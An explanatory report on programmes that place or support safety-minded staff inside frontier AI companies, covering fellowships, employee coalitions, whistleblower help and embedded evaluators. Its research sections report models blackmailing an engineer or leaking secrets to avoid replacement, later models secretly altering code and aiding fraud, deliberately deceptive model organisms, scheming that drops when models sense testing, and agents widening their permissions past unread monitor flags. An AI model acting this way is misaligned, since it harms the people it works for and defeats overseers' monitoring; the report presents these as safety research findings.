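# Fellowships and secondments that place safety-minded staff inside AI companies

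## What counts as placing safety-minded staff in an AI company

Some programmes try to reduce the danger from advanced AI by bringing people who worry about catastrophic risk into frontier AI companies, or by training and supporting such people who already work there. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general AI models. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. An insider is anyone who works inside a frontier AI company and wants to reduce that risk, whatever their job title. Programmes that produce or support insiders are a kind of field-building, which means increasing the number, skill or influence of the people working on a problem rather than working on the problem directly.

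### What the companies and their safety staff do

A frontier AI company trains a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers. It then trains the model further on tasks and feedback until the model can hold a conversation, write software or work for hours on its own. The company sells access to the model but usually uses it internally first, so some of the risk arises before the public release.

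Some safety staff do alignment research, which aims to make models do what people ask of them. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a 2023 project at Anthropic in which Evan Hubinger's team set out to build a deceptive version of the company's model, Claude, to learn whether standard training would remove the deception. The model's hidden goal would be to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Companies also work with outsiders on alignment research. For *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained models to reason about a written rule against covert behaviour before acting. Covert behaviour fell steeply in their tests, though this may be partly because the models recognised that they were being tested.

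Other staff test the models. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team stress-tests each new version of Claude to see what damage it could help people do, according to CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes a 2024 session in which a member of that team launched a thousand copies of a model with instructions to break into simulated computers and websites. Results like these inform the company's rules for when it may release a model. In autumn 2024, those rules committed Anthropic to delay a release if a model came close to certain capabilities, such as giving significant help with a biological or chemical weapon, until the company had fixes in place.

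Security staff protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, from theft. They and other staff also monitor the AI agents that the company runs internally. This monitoring is newer and still has gaps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found new vulnerabilities.

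People who fear a catastrophe want influence over these decisions because the companies still make most of them. California, Illinois and New York have passed AI laws, but Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that events now move too fast to wait for governments, and that staff who object loudly have leverage because the companies are afraid of losing talent. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, similarly argues that so few people can build a frontier model that even recent hires can affect how a company tests one. The essay acknowledges that perhaps no single employee can block a release, and that executives control the budgets. Anyone who accepts Anthropic's longstanding position that safety research requires building advanced models also has a purely scientific reason to work at a company that builds them.

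The worry has become respectable among AI industry leaders. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging restraint in developing the most advanced systems, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk quickly endorsed it, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

### How many people work on safety

Nobody outside the AI companies has a firm figure for how many of their staff work on safety. The most recent count with a stated method appears in Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), a Bloomberg opinion column from March, which Mint also ran as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. The companies declined to give numbers, so Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to investigate. It found 373 people working on safety at OpenAI,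 Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3 per cent of an estimated workforce of more than 11,000.

Glass.ai made its estimate by crawling LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for signs of safety-related work. It defined safety broadly, to include alignment, security and efforts to keep chatbots from sending users into psychosis. The firm counted people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people who find and report flaws. Olson describes the 373 people counted as working full time on safety, which is hard to reconcile with including bug bounty participants. A crawl of public pages will also miss people whose profiles are vague. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all complained that the estimate was too low, but none supplied a better one. Anthropic, with 119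 people in the count, replied that safety ran through all its key teams and was "not siloed into one function".

A narrower definition gives a much smaller number. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that there are about 620 full-time equivalent technical AI safety researchers worldwide, including 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The Glass.ai total, excluding Anthropic's 119, is 254 people across OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, compared with 45 at the first two in the narrower count. The counts come from different years and only the larger one includes xAI, but much of the gap must come from different definitions of who qualifies. The definition affects how large a programme looks, because ten new people would add about 8 per cent to Anthropic's 119 but a third to Google DeepMind's 30.

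Neither figure counts the safety-minded people inside AI companies. Someone who works on chatbots and mental health may have no interest in extinction risk, and an engineer who thinks mostly about that risk may work on a team that no crawler would flag as safety-related.

### Three designs and four questions

A research fellowship is a paid, fixed-term research post with mentors. OpenAI and Anthropic each run one, and companies often use fellowships to find future staff.

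An employee programme offers training, coaching or peer support to people who already work at an AI company, and they stay in their current jobs. The AI Leadership Collective is one example.

In a secondment, a person works at a host organisation for a fixed term while still employed by a home employer, then returns to that employer. A government scientist who spent a year on a company's testing team and then returned to the ministry would be a secondee.

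Organisers use words like "fellow" and "embedded" loosely, so four questions distinguish these designs better than their names do. The answers below are typical.

| | Who employs the person? | Who pays? | Who chooses the work? | Can the person change company practice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research fellowship | The company, a partner organisation or nobody (a stipend) | The company or a donor | The fellow and the mentors | Seldom during the fellowship; more if a job follows |
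| Employee programme | The AI company | The company pays the salary; the programme's own costs may fall to donors | The person's managers | Yes, as far as the job and the person's standing reach |
| Secondment | The home employer | The home employer, the host or a third party | Usually the host, within an agreement | Yes, while the posting lasts and where the host allows it |

Who employs a person and who pays them are separate questions, because the two can be different organizations. A university may employ a secondee while the host company pays, in which case the host can end the arrangement without firing anyone. It also matters whether the person can choose what to work on, because otherwise they may never get to study the risk that brought them there.

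The whole approach depends on whether the people placed change company practice. A safety initiative is a change that employees start or carry through in how a company trains, tests, secures or releases models, or in how it handles staff concerns. Someone can do excellent safety research inside a company for years without causing such a change.

### Cases at the edge

A research fellowship funded by an AI company does not necessarily place the fellow inside the company. OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship for outside researchers with a monthly stipend, computing resources and OpenAI mentors. Fellows can work remotely or from a shared office in Berkeley, but they get no access to the company's internal systems. They may write papers that OpenAI's staff read and use, as any academic might. They are placed only if they later take a job at the company, so a programme that reports such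 fellows as "placed" at a frontier company counts them too early.

Suppose an engineer on a training team, with no safety title, notices that nobody checks whether a model behaves differently once it has access to the internet. The engineer writes a test, argues for it over several months, and gets the team to run it before every release. If the motive was to reduce catastrophic risk, this person is an insider and the test is a safety initiative, whatever the engineer's job title. Anthropic's complaint about the Glass.ai count has some force here. A programme deserves credit if it recruited the engineer, or if its coaching made the difference during those months of argument, but not if the engineer would have done the same without it.

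An outside evaluator with a desk at the company is harder to classify. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

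METR employs these six people. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies and is funded by donations and public bodies. It seems to have wide latitude over what to examine, since Anthropic keeps narrowly scoped investigations for evaluators on its lowest tier of access. The arrangement looks much like a secondment, but a secondee normally does the host's work, whereas the METR team does METR's work on Anthropic's premises. METR's influence comes mainly from publishing its findings, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can only require narrow redactions, and METR may dispute these in public. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, who are not counted as bank staff. Embedded evaluators belong beside the three designs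 as a form of outside scrutiny, because calling them insiders would obscure the independence that makes their findings valuable.

Some other embedded evaluators come closer to counting as secondees. OpenAI signed up four outside organisations in November 2026. One of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will study the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make safety improvements. The newsletter writer thezvi remarks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. It does, and that makes it more like a secondment than METR's arrangement is, because people employed elsewhere work on the host's problem and their findings directly inform the host's practice.

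Apollo Research's team at OpenAI has tighter limits. Six people will work inside the company for four months with scoped access, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. It also reports that none of the four organisations can read the internal Slack channels where staff talk to one another.

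Funding sources also vary. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Because no standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it, as Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the term "embedded" currently specifies only where someone works.

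### The argument for placement

Behind every programme of this kind stands a theory of change, the chain of steps by which it is supposed to produce its final effect. Programmes word theirs differently, but the common core comes to four premises:

1. The programme adds insiders to frontier AI companies, or makes the insiders already there more effective.
2. Insiders can change what the companies do.
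3. Those changes reduce catastrophic risk.
4. The reduction in risk exceeds both the harm the programme does and the value of what the same people would have achieved elsewhere.

If all four hold, the programme is a good use of people and money. The argument fails if any one of them does, however strong the others are. Each is a matter of degree. A programme could bring in dozens of people who win many small changes and still do little good, because the changes hardly affect the risks that matter.

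Premise 1 includes a comparison with what would have happened without the programme, which evaluators call additionality. A fellow whom the company would have hired anyway does not add to the number of insiders. Each design has to meet this premise differently. Research fellows count only if a company hires them. Members of an employee programme already work at the company, so the programme has to show that they became more effective. A secondment adds someone to the company, but the changes that person makes must outlast the posting.

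The harms in premise 4 include acceleration and safety-washing. Acceleration is the faster development of more capable AI, to which a talented insider may contribute just by being good at the job. Safety-washing occurs when a company uses visible safety work to look responsible without reducing risk to match. Capture occurs when people meant to judge the host company independently gradually adopt its outlook. It undermines premises 2 and 3, because a captured insider keeps the job, and so still counts under premise 1, but no longer presses for the changes those premises require.

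## Fellowships that lead into the companies

A company that mentors a research fellow can watch the person work for months before deciding whether to offer them a job. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why AI safety organisations value this. They have few people who can supervise newcomers, so a bad hire does them a lot of harm, and they learn more from working with someone than from credentials, interviews or even publications. Among the company fellowships, Anthropic's has the clearest published record of turning outsiders into safety staff.

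### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic launched its fellowship programme as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, who would start in March 2025 and do safety research full-time for six months. Its researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year, and the company wanted to do more. It mainly sought mid-career engineers and researchers who were interested in AI safety but unsure how to move into it. Anthropic wanted each fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author.

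The programme now takes several cohorts a year, and Anthropic says it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Fellowships now last four months, less than before, and cover a wider range of subjects. Fellows can work on scalable oversight (supervising models that may be more capable than their supervisors) or on AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing damage even if it tries to. Others build "model organisms", models with a deliberate flaw for researchers to study, or work on interpretability, security or model welfare.

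Anthropic fellows no longer necessarily work on safety, though. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a university careers notice from September, lists five tracks for the January 2027 cohort: safety, security, economics and policy, "ML Systems & Performance", and "Reinforcement Learning". The notice gives only the names of the last two, but they sound closer to making models faster and more capable than to making them safe.

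Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, manages applications and interviews for Anthropic's fellowship. Candidates submit an application with references, then complete technical assessments, interviews and finally a research discussion. They must be able to program fluently in Python and already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, but they need no doctorate, publications or experience in machine learning. For the cohorts that started in May and July 2026, Anthropic sought people who wanted to reduce catastrophic risk and would be interested in a full-time job at the company, so the fellowship is partly a way to assess potential employees.

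Fellows in those cohorts each received $3,850 a week in the United States or £2,310 in Britain. The American rate comes to about $65,000 over four months. Anthropic also budgeted around $15,000 a month for computing power for each fellow's experiments. Potential mentors included Jan Leike, a former co-leader of OpenAI's superalignment team, and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. Mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with them. Fellows therefore have real freedom, but mostly within the range of projects that the company's researchers propose.

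Anthropic's fellows are outside the company in most practical respects during their four months. Anthropic said at the launch that they would not officially be employees, and it still treated them as a separate group in its 2026 posting. They receive a stipend and are not subject to the company's visa and location rules for staff. They work remotely or from shared offices in Berkeley and London, which their mentors visit. They run most of their experiments on open-source models or on the interfaces that Anthropic and other companies sell to the public.

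Anthropic runs other fellowships differently. Its STEM Fellows and Conceptual Reasoning Fellows, who start in January 2027, will work at its San Francisco headquarters on fixed-term contracts and earn between $100,000 and $167,000 for four months, according to Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships*. Anthropic already uses datasets and tests from an earlier pilot, which had more than 20 STEM Fellows, in training Claude. These fellows' work affects the model more directly than the safety fellows' work does, but their job is to make Claude better at science and at hard questions of judgement.

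### Papers and job offers

In its posting for the 2026 cohorts, Anthropic reported that over 80 per cent of earlier fellows had produced papers. It now reports that over 65 per cent have published work from their fellowship. The drop may mean little, because recent fellows have had less time to publish. Their work includes Petri, an open-source tool for auditing how models behave, and a method for tracing some of the internal steps a model takes to reach an answer. Fellows also built AI agents that found $4.6 million worth of vulnerabilities in blockchain contracts, along with two previously unknown flaws.

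The best-known hiring figure comes from the same posting, which had a deadline of 12 January 2026. Over 40 per cent of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer from Anthropic, though the company did not guarantee offers to future fellows. The figure does not show how many fellows it covers, how many accepted, which teams they joined, how long they stayed, or how many Anthropic would have hired anyway.

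Anthropic gives a more useful figure in its call for the January 2027 cohort, where it says that over 35 per cent of fellows from past cohorts joined the company to work full time on AI safety. The older, higher figure counted offers rather than hires, so the difference is not evidence of a decline. Thirty-five per cent of 200 people would be about 70 hires, though the true number may be smaller because the 200 may include fellows who have not finished. Even 50 would be a lot for a company where Glass.ai counted 119 people working on safety. Unless Glass.ai missed most of the safety staff, the fellowship has become one of Anthropic's main ways of recruiting them.

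### Whether fellows' research changed the company

The fellows' most prominent project is perhaps the one on "subliminal learning", which was published in *Nature* in April 2026. Two fellows, Alex Cloud and Minh Le, studied with colleagues what happens when developers train a "student" model on the output of a "teacher" model, a common way to make a cheaper model. For example, they instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers unrelated to owls. Then they trained another copy of GPT-4.1 on the numbers.

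Student models trained this way named the teacher model's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent when the teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). When the teacher was misaligned, meaning disposed to act against what people want, the student also gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations. The title of Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* quotes one student model's advice to a user who had had enough of her husband.

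This matters to companies that train new models on the output of old ones, because checking the data for bad content would not catch the problem. The effect mostly appears when teacher and student share the same underlying model. Cloud said in VentureBeat's *Subliminal learning* that this suggests a straightforward precaution, using a teacher from a different model family. There is no public sign that Anthropic or any other company has done this or otherwise changed how it generates training data because of the study.

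The effect may also be narrower than it first looked. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of further training that saves computation by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and adjusting a small set of added ones. If that is right, a company that retrains all of a model's weights may face less risk. But the paper cannot settle what caused the original result, because the *Nature* experiments relied on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and OpenAI does not disclose how its further-training service works. The paper therefore concentrates on models with public weights.

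The project helped connect people with the company. Live Science describes Cloud as a researcher at Anthropic, and Le co-authored the company's later work on training Claude to behave well. A fellowship can influence a company through someone the company hires, even if the company doesn't use the paper.

#### The blackmail study

The second project gave models a reason to turn against their employer. Fellows put 16 models from several companies into simulated offices where the models could read sensitive information and send emails on their own. In the best-known scenario, a model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair. Anthropic had first reported that Claude Opus 4 would often threaten to reveal the affair. As the software developer Simon Willison recounts, the company then published the wider study. Models from every developer at least sometimes resorted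 to blackmail or leaked secrets to competitors when they had no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of runs.

There is good evidence that the company changed its practice in this case. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has significantly updated its safety training since Claude 4. The paper traces the failure mainly to the earlier training, in which nearly all the examples meant to teach Claude good conduct were ordinary chats without tools. The model had therefore learned little about how to behave when it had tools to use.

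They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples of the assistant behaving well when faced with similar temptations. Across three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, this cut the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the example answers also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A set of examples in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as a set 28 times its size that imitated the tests. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this evaluation.

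It is harder to judge how much credit the fellows deserve. Anthropic had found the same kind of behaviour in its own alignment assessment while training Claude 4, so it would probably have worked on the problem without them. Their study did add a comparison across the industry and a public test that later models could pass or fail. A perfect score on that test is also weaker evidence than it looks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour rate on it was close to zero after training on similar scenarios, but in unfamiliar situations the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

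Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found new failures in newer models. In their simulations, models secretly altered code, helped a user commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence later events, and coached people to disclose confidential information. Aengus Lynch did this work as an Anthropic fellow but did not join the company's staff, and he now works at Theorem, a start-up. Two of his co-authors work at Anthropic, so the research still reached the company.

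Anthropic itself makes the strongest claim of influence for a less famous project, in which one fellow developed a way to respond quickly to new jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Given only a handful of example attacks, the method can block the whole class they belong to. Anthropic says the method became a key component of its ASL-3 deployment safeguards, the stricter protections it applies to models that might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. If so, a fellow changed how the company releases models without having any authority over releases. But Anthropic makes this claim on a recruitment page and does not explain there what the safeguards would have looked like without the method.

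### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI announced its own fellowship on 6 April 2026, hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. The pilot runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, with a shared office at Constellation in Berkeley. Fellows receive a stipend, compute and mentoring, and OpenAI expects each of them to produce a substantial piece of research by the end, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). The priority areas include safety evaluation, the oversight of AI agents and the most severe kinds of misuse.

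The two companies' fellows probably have similar working days. They may share a building, and one team at Constellation supports both programmes as well as Constellation's own Astra Fellowship. The companies differ in what they want from fellows afterwards. Anthropic looks for people who would consider a job there and reports how many fellows it hires. OpenAI advertised for "external researchers", described their work as independent, and mentioned no route to a job, although it hopes to "develop the next generation of talent".

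For this reason the OpenAI fellowship funds outsiders more than it places staff. Without access to internal systems, a fellow can test the models OpenAI sells but not those it is still training or using only in-house. A fellow who finds something alarming can tell a mentor or publish it, but has no part in what the company does next. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) similarly criticises the programme for pointing outsiders towards safety questions "at arm's length" without restoring safety teams inside the company. The criticism is fair, but a fellowship for outsiders can still produce good research, and OpenAI never presented it as a replacement for those teams.

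OpenAI promised to notify successful applicants by 25 July. By early December, more than halfway through the term, it had apparently not announced who the fellows were or what they had found. Their research is not due until February, so the lack of an announcement does not indicate failure.

### MATS and LASR Labs

Many people who want a safety job at a frontier AI company first go through an independent programme. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is among the largest. It matches fellows with mentors for 12 weeks in Berkeley, London or online. For summer 2026 it offered a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 compute budget, housing, meals and a research manager, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. About 2,200 people applied for that cohort, and MATS made about 120 offers. A language model screened out the weakest applications and helped score the rest, and then mentors ranked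 their own applicants.

Some of those mentors work for the companies. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* describes a stream, a group of projects under related mentors, and provisionally lists 18 OpenAI employees for it. One example project is an automatic reviewer that approves or refuses an AI coding agent's requests for permissions beyond its sandbox, the closed environment it runs in. One of the stream's mentors leads a team whose oversight systems OpenAI already uses. Fellows can submit a paper, benchmark or dataset, as in OpenAI's own fellowship, but also "production-quality tooling". Some projects use production data, though it is unclear whether fellows would see it. On paper, this independent programme brings some fellows closer to OpenAI's daily practice than the company's own fellowship does.

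LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs) focuses more on producing a research paper. Participants work in London for 13 weeks in teams of three or four, each with an experienced supervisor. They spend the first week learning to judge which projects are worth doing and the other twelve writing and submitting a paper. They receive £15,000 for living expenses. Recent cohorts had three papers accepted to the main conference at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning venue. Past and present supervisors include researchers at Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

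LASR Labs says that 90 per cent of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. MATS reports 80 per cent for those who graduated before 2025, and adds that 10 per cent have co-founded AI safety start-ups. These figures cover the whole field, and neither programme publishes a count of alumni by company. The employers that LASR Labs gives as examples are mostly research groups, public bodies and a funder. OpenAI is the only frontier AI company among them, and at least one alumnus joined its team that evaluates dangerous capabilities.

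Surveys of MATS alumni do not show what share went on to work at AI companies. utilistrutil (2024), in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, summarises replies from 72 people, 46 per cent of the alumni of the first four programmes. Of these, 78 per cent were working on alignment or control, but that includes people doing research on their own. A later analysis by MATS (2026) uses a survey from the third quarter of 2025 and has a column headed "frontier lab", with values between 50 and 100 per cent depending on the cohort. These should not be read as placement rates, because the analysis does not define the term and between 83 and 100 per cent of respondents in the same cohorts also count as working at an AI safety organisation. In the latest cohort the two columns are 100 and 94 per cent, so they must overlap almost completely. The alumni also chose whether to reply, and MATS warns that the successful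 ones were more likely to.

The roles are as unclear as the numbers, but not all of them are in safety. Three alumni in the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* described themselves as working on AI capabilities. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, and another combined alignment and pretraining work there. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model and gives it most of its general ability. Someone in that job may still push for safety from inside the company, but a programme that counts the job as a success is making a different claim from one that counts a job in alignment research.

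### What a fellow leaves with

| | Skills and output | Route to a company job | Internal access during the fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Four months of research with company mentors, usually a paper | Over 35 per cent of past fellows joined Anthropic | Little; mostly public tools |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly five months of research with company mentors; a paper, benchmark or dataset | None stated | None |
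| MATS | Twelve weeks of research with a mentor, who may work at a company | Contacts and references; no count by company | Unclear; may depend on the mentor |
| LASR Labs | Thirteen weeks in a team, ending in a paper | A publication and a supervisor's support; no count by company | None advertised |

All four teach research skills, but these may not be the main reason participants get hired. In the 2025 survey, 32 MATS alumni credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. A fellowship at Anthropic offers the same benefits more directly, because the mentor who gets to know the fellow's work already works at the company that may hire them.

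None of these programmes gives a fellow authority over how a company trains or releases a model. A job brings internal access, but not necessarily much authority. According to the forum post on career capital, frontier AI companies treat safety research and its implementation in products as separate roles, so a former fellow on a research team may still have to persuade colleagues elsewhere to use what the team finds. Anthropic did use a fellow's jailbreak method, but this depended on someone already at the company building it into the safeguards.

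## Programmes for people who already work at the companies

Such a handover depends on an employee who wants the company to adopt a safety practice and has to get it done from within. The AI Leadership Collective set out to help these employees.

### The AI Leadership Collective

Its founders, Cecilia Callas and Rupi Sureshkumar, took the Collective through the winter 2024/25 programme of Catalyze Impact, an incubator for new AI safety organisations. Between them they had two decades of industry experience, some of it in trust and safety, the work of keeping abuse off online platforms. They argued that AI companies make the critical decisions internally while much of the safety expertise is outside them, and they wanted to connect the two through a fellowship for employees at frontier AI companies.

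The founders planned a pilot for 25 fellows. It would open with a three-day retreat in the San Francisco Bay Area, where each fellow would write a plan for a safety initiative at their own company. Three months of weekly learning groups, mentoring and practical help would follow. The founders reported interest from employees at companies including Anthropic and Microsoft. Project ideas included industry-wide risk benchmarks and boards that would review models across companies.

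The founders asked for $264,000 to run the pilot over six months, or $532,000 for a full year with two cohorts and 50 fellows. Both budgets come to about $10,600 per fellow. Anthropic's stipend and computing budget for a safety fellow in the United States total about $125,000 over four months. The Collective could cost less because its fellows would stay on their companies' payrolls.

The plan was to judge the pilot by whether fellows completed their projects and whether safety metrics improved at their organisations. Completion is easy to check, but a company's safety metrics depend on so many other decisions that a few fellows could hardly change them in three months, and it would be hard to tell whether the fellows had caused any improvement.

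The pilot may never have happened. The Collective has apparently published no results, and there is no public trace of a cohort. A later biography of Callas on the website of the lecture series CreativeMornings describes her as a recent graduate of the incubator who now focuses on AI safety communications. By 2026 she was working at Anthropic, helping to communicate the importance of AI safety, according to Esalen's *Cecilia Callas*. Neither biography mentions the Collective. A cohort could have met in confidence, but a programme seeking money for a second cohort would normally advertise its first. The Collective is useful as an example of a design, but it provides no evidence about whether the design works.

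### Advice for individual employees

Some employees don't yet know whether to start a project, organise their colleagues, speak out or leave. 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, directs staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, and people who expect to join those companies soon, to its free advising service. According to its *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, people fill in a short application, and those the advisers think they can help get a one-on-one video call. Some also get introductions.

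80,000 Hours already had a career review on whether to take a job at such a company, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). 80,000 Hours tells people who work at one that they have rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon, and gives three examples from OpenAI. Current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung, who led the company's governance work, is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo left and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast.

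80,000 Hours offers these as examples of leverage and does not claim that its advice produced them. Two of the three involve people who left their companies. A programme that measured its success by the number of insiders would have to count those departures as losses, but an adviser who cares only about reducing risk can recommend leaving.

### Collective pressure

In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Two days later Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. She encouraged people staying in their jobs to ask how to use their leverage, according to a New York Times report in The Irish Times. The Coalition had begun as an informal project to create "stronger safeguards" and to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments".

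By November the Coalition was supporting interested employees and looking into ways to do more. The blogger Scott Alexander explains how American labour law could help in *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, on Astral Codex Ten. When two or more workers act together over their working conditions, the law treats this as "concerted activity", and their employer may not fire them for it, even if they have held no vote and have no recognised union.

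The protection covers only working conditions. Alexander thinks many safety demands qualify, including those about whistleblower protection, audits and the staffing of safety teams. A demand to slow the automation of AI research might also qualify, because that automation would eliminate the researchers' own jobs. The danger of human extinction probably doesn't qualify, because a general disaster counts only if it would harm working conditions more than it harms everything else. Employees could still strike over it, but the company could then lawfully fire them.

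Alexander argues that this hardly matters, because leading researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and a company would not dare to lose dozens at once. That may be true of a large group of famous researchers, but it is less reassuring for a policy analyst, or for an engineer whose visa depends on the job. A commenter on *What if AI safety employees unionised* points out that union contracts can address some of these weaknesses, with clauses on immigration, severance, share vesting and dismissal only for just cause. But winning such a contract takes far more organisation than having two people sign a complaint.

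Employees already apply pressure without a programme. More than a thousand signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter asking the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to report on a dispute at that company. Some workers joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed and the group chats they belonged to, according to two people who spoke to the New York Times. They seem to lack an organisation that outlasts the news coverage of a dispute. Such organisations are rare in the industry. *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* (Andrias) notes that Google DeepMind's British staff decided to unionise in May 2026, but that only 1.3 per cent of American workers in professional and technical services belong to a union.

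### Help with disclosure

More Light helps people who take information about a company to the authorities, the courts or the public. Its founder, Jay Ready, took it through the same incubator as the AI Leadership Collective and sought about $700,000 for the first year, including an emergency fund. More Light said then that it was already protecting one person in a dispute with a major AI company, and that person's witnesses. It defined success as no further harm to insiders and legal pressure that leads to meaningful change at the companies.

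One of More Light's co-founders describes the service in the guide *How to Stay Healthy and Well*. The organisation was building a network of lawyers, security specialists, therapists and media experts, and it also helps people assess threats and preserve evidence. The co-founder reports receiving a veiled threat from the leader of an AI company. Large law firms then declined the case, apparently because an executive from the company had consulted each of them first, creating a conflict of interest. This account explains why More Light wants lawyers lined up before anyone needs them, but outsiders cannot check it because the guide doesn't name the company.

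Psst, a nonprofit that Alexander recommends, gives legal advice to concerned tech workers. Its lawyers also advise people thinking of quitting, some of whom may be able to win a concession by threatening to leave.

These services need a different relationship with the employer than the AI Leadership Collective did. A fellow who wants to change a testing procedure needs the company's cooperation, whereas a whistleblower may have to hide from it. If one organisation offered both kinds of help, a manager would have good reason to wonder whether an employee using it was whistleblowing.

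### One fellowship from start to finish

The following case and its numbers are invented. It uses the Collective's plan of a retreat followed by three months of support, with a check six months later.

An engineer maintains the systems that run a frontier AI company's internal AI agents. A monitor flags any agent that does something suspicious, such as trying to widen its own permissions, and she doubts that anyone reads all the flags. The programme selects her because she has found a specific problem, her colleagues trust her and she expects to stay for at least another year. It turns down an applicant who wants to stop the next training run, because three months of coaching would be far too little to achieve that.

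She comes to the retreat with a bigger idea, a rule that any agent with uncleared flags must stop running until someone clears them. Her coach asks who could approve it, and the answer is a vice-president she has never met. They cut the plan down to a rota in which one person a day reads every flag and records what they did about it. Before proposing it, she counts the previous month's flags and finds that nobody opened 70 of the 200.

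Next she needs a sponsor who can assign staff time to the rota and has a reason to want it. Her manager is sympathetic but busy. She goes to the head of security operations because he would have to explain an unread flag after an accident, and he agrees to a four-week trial with two teams.

The coach used to run incident response at a bank and knows only that alerts from "a monitoring system" go unread. The coach and the fellow rehearse the objection she will most likely hear, that the rota will waste engineers' time. She decides to measure the time it takes, which turns out to be 25 minutes a day. In the weekly peer group, another fellow describes a similar rota that collapsed when the person running it went on leave, so she trains a deputy.

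In the third month she hands the rota to the security team, which adds it to its regular duties and names someone to run it.

Six months later the programme asks her and the sponsor, separately, whether the rota still exists and what it has changed. It does still exist, and someone now opens 95 per cent of flags within a day. Two flags have led the company to take permissions away from an agent. The sponsor says he had meant to set up something similar the following year, so the programme can claim only to have brought the change forward by some months.

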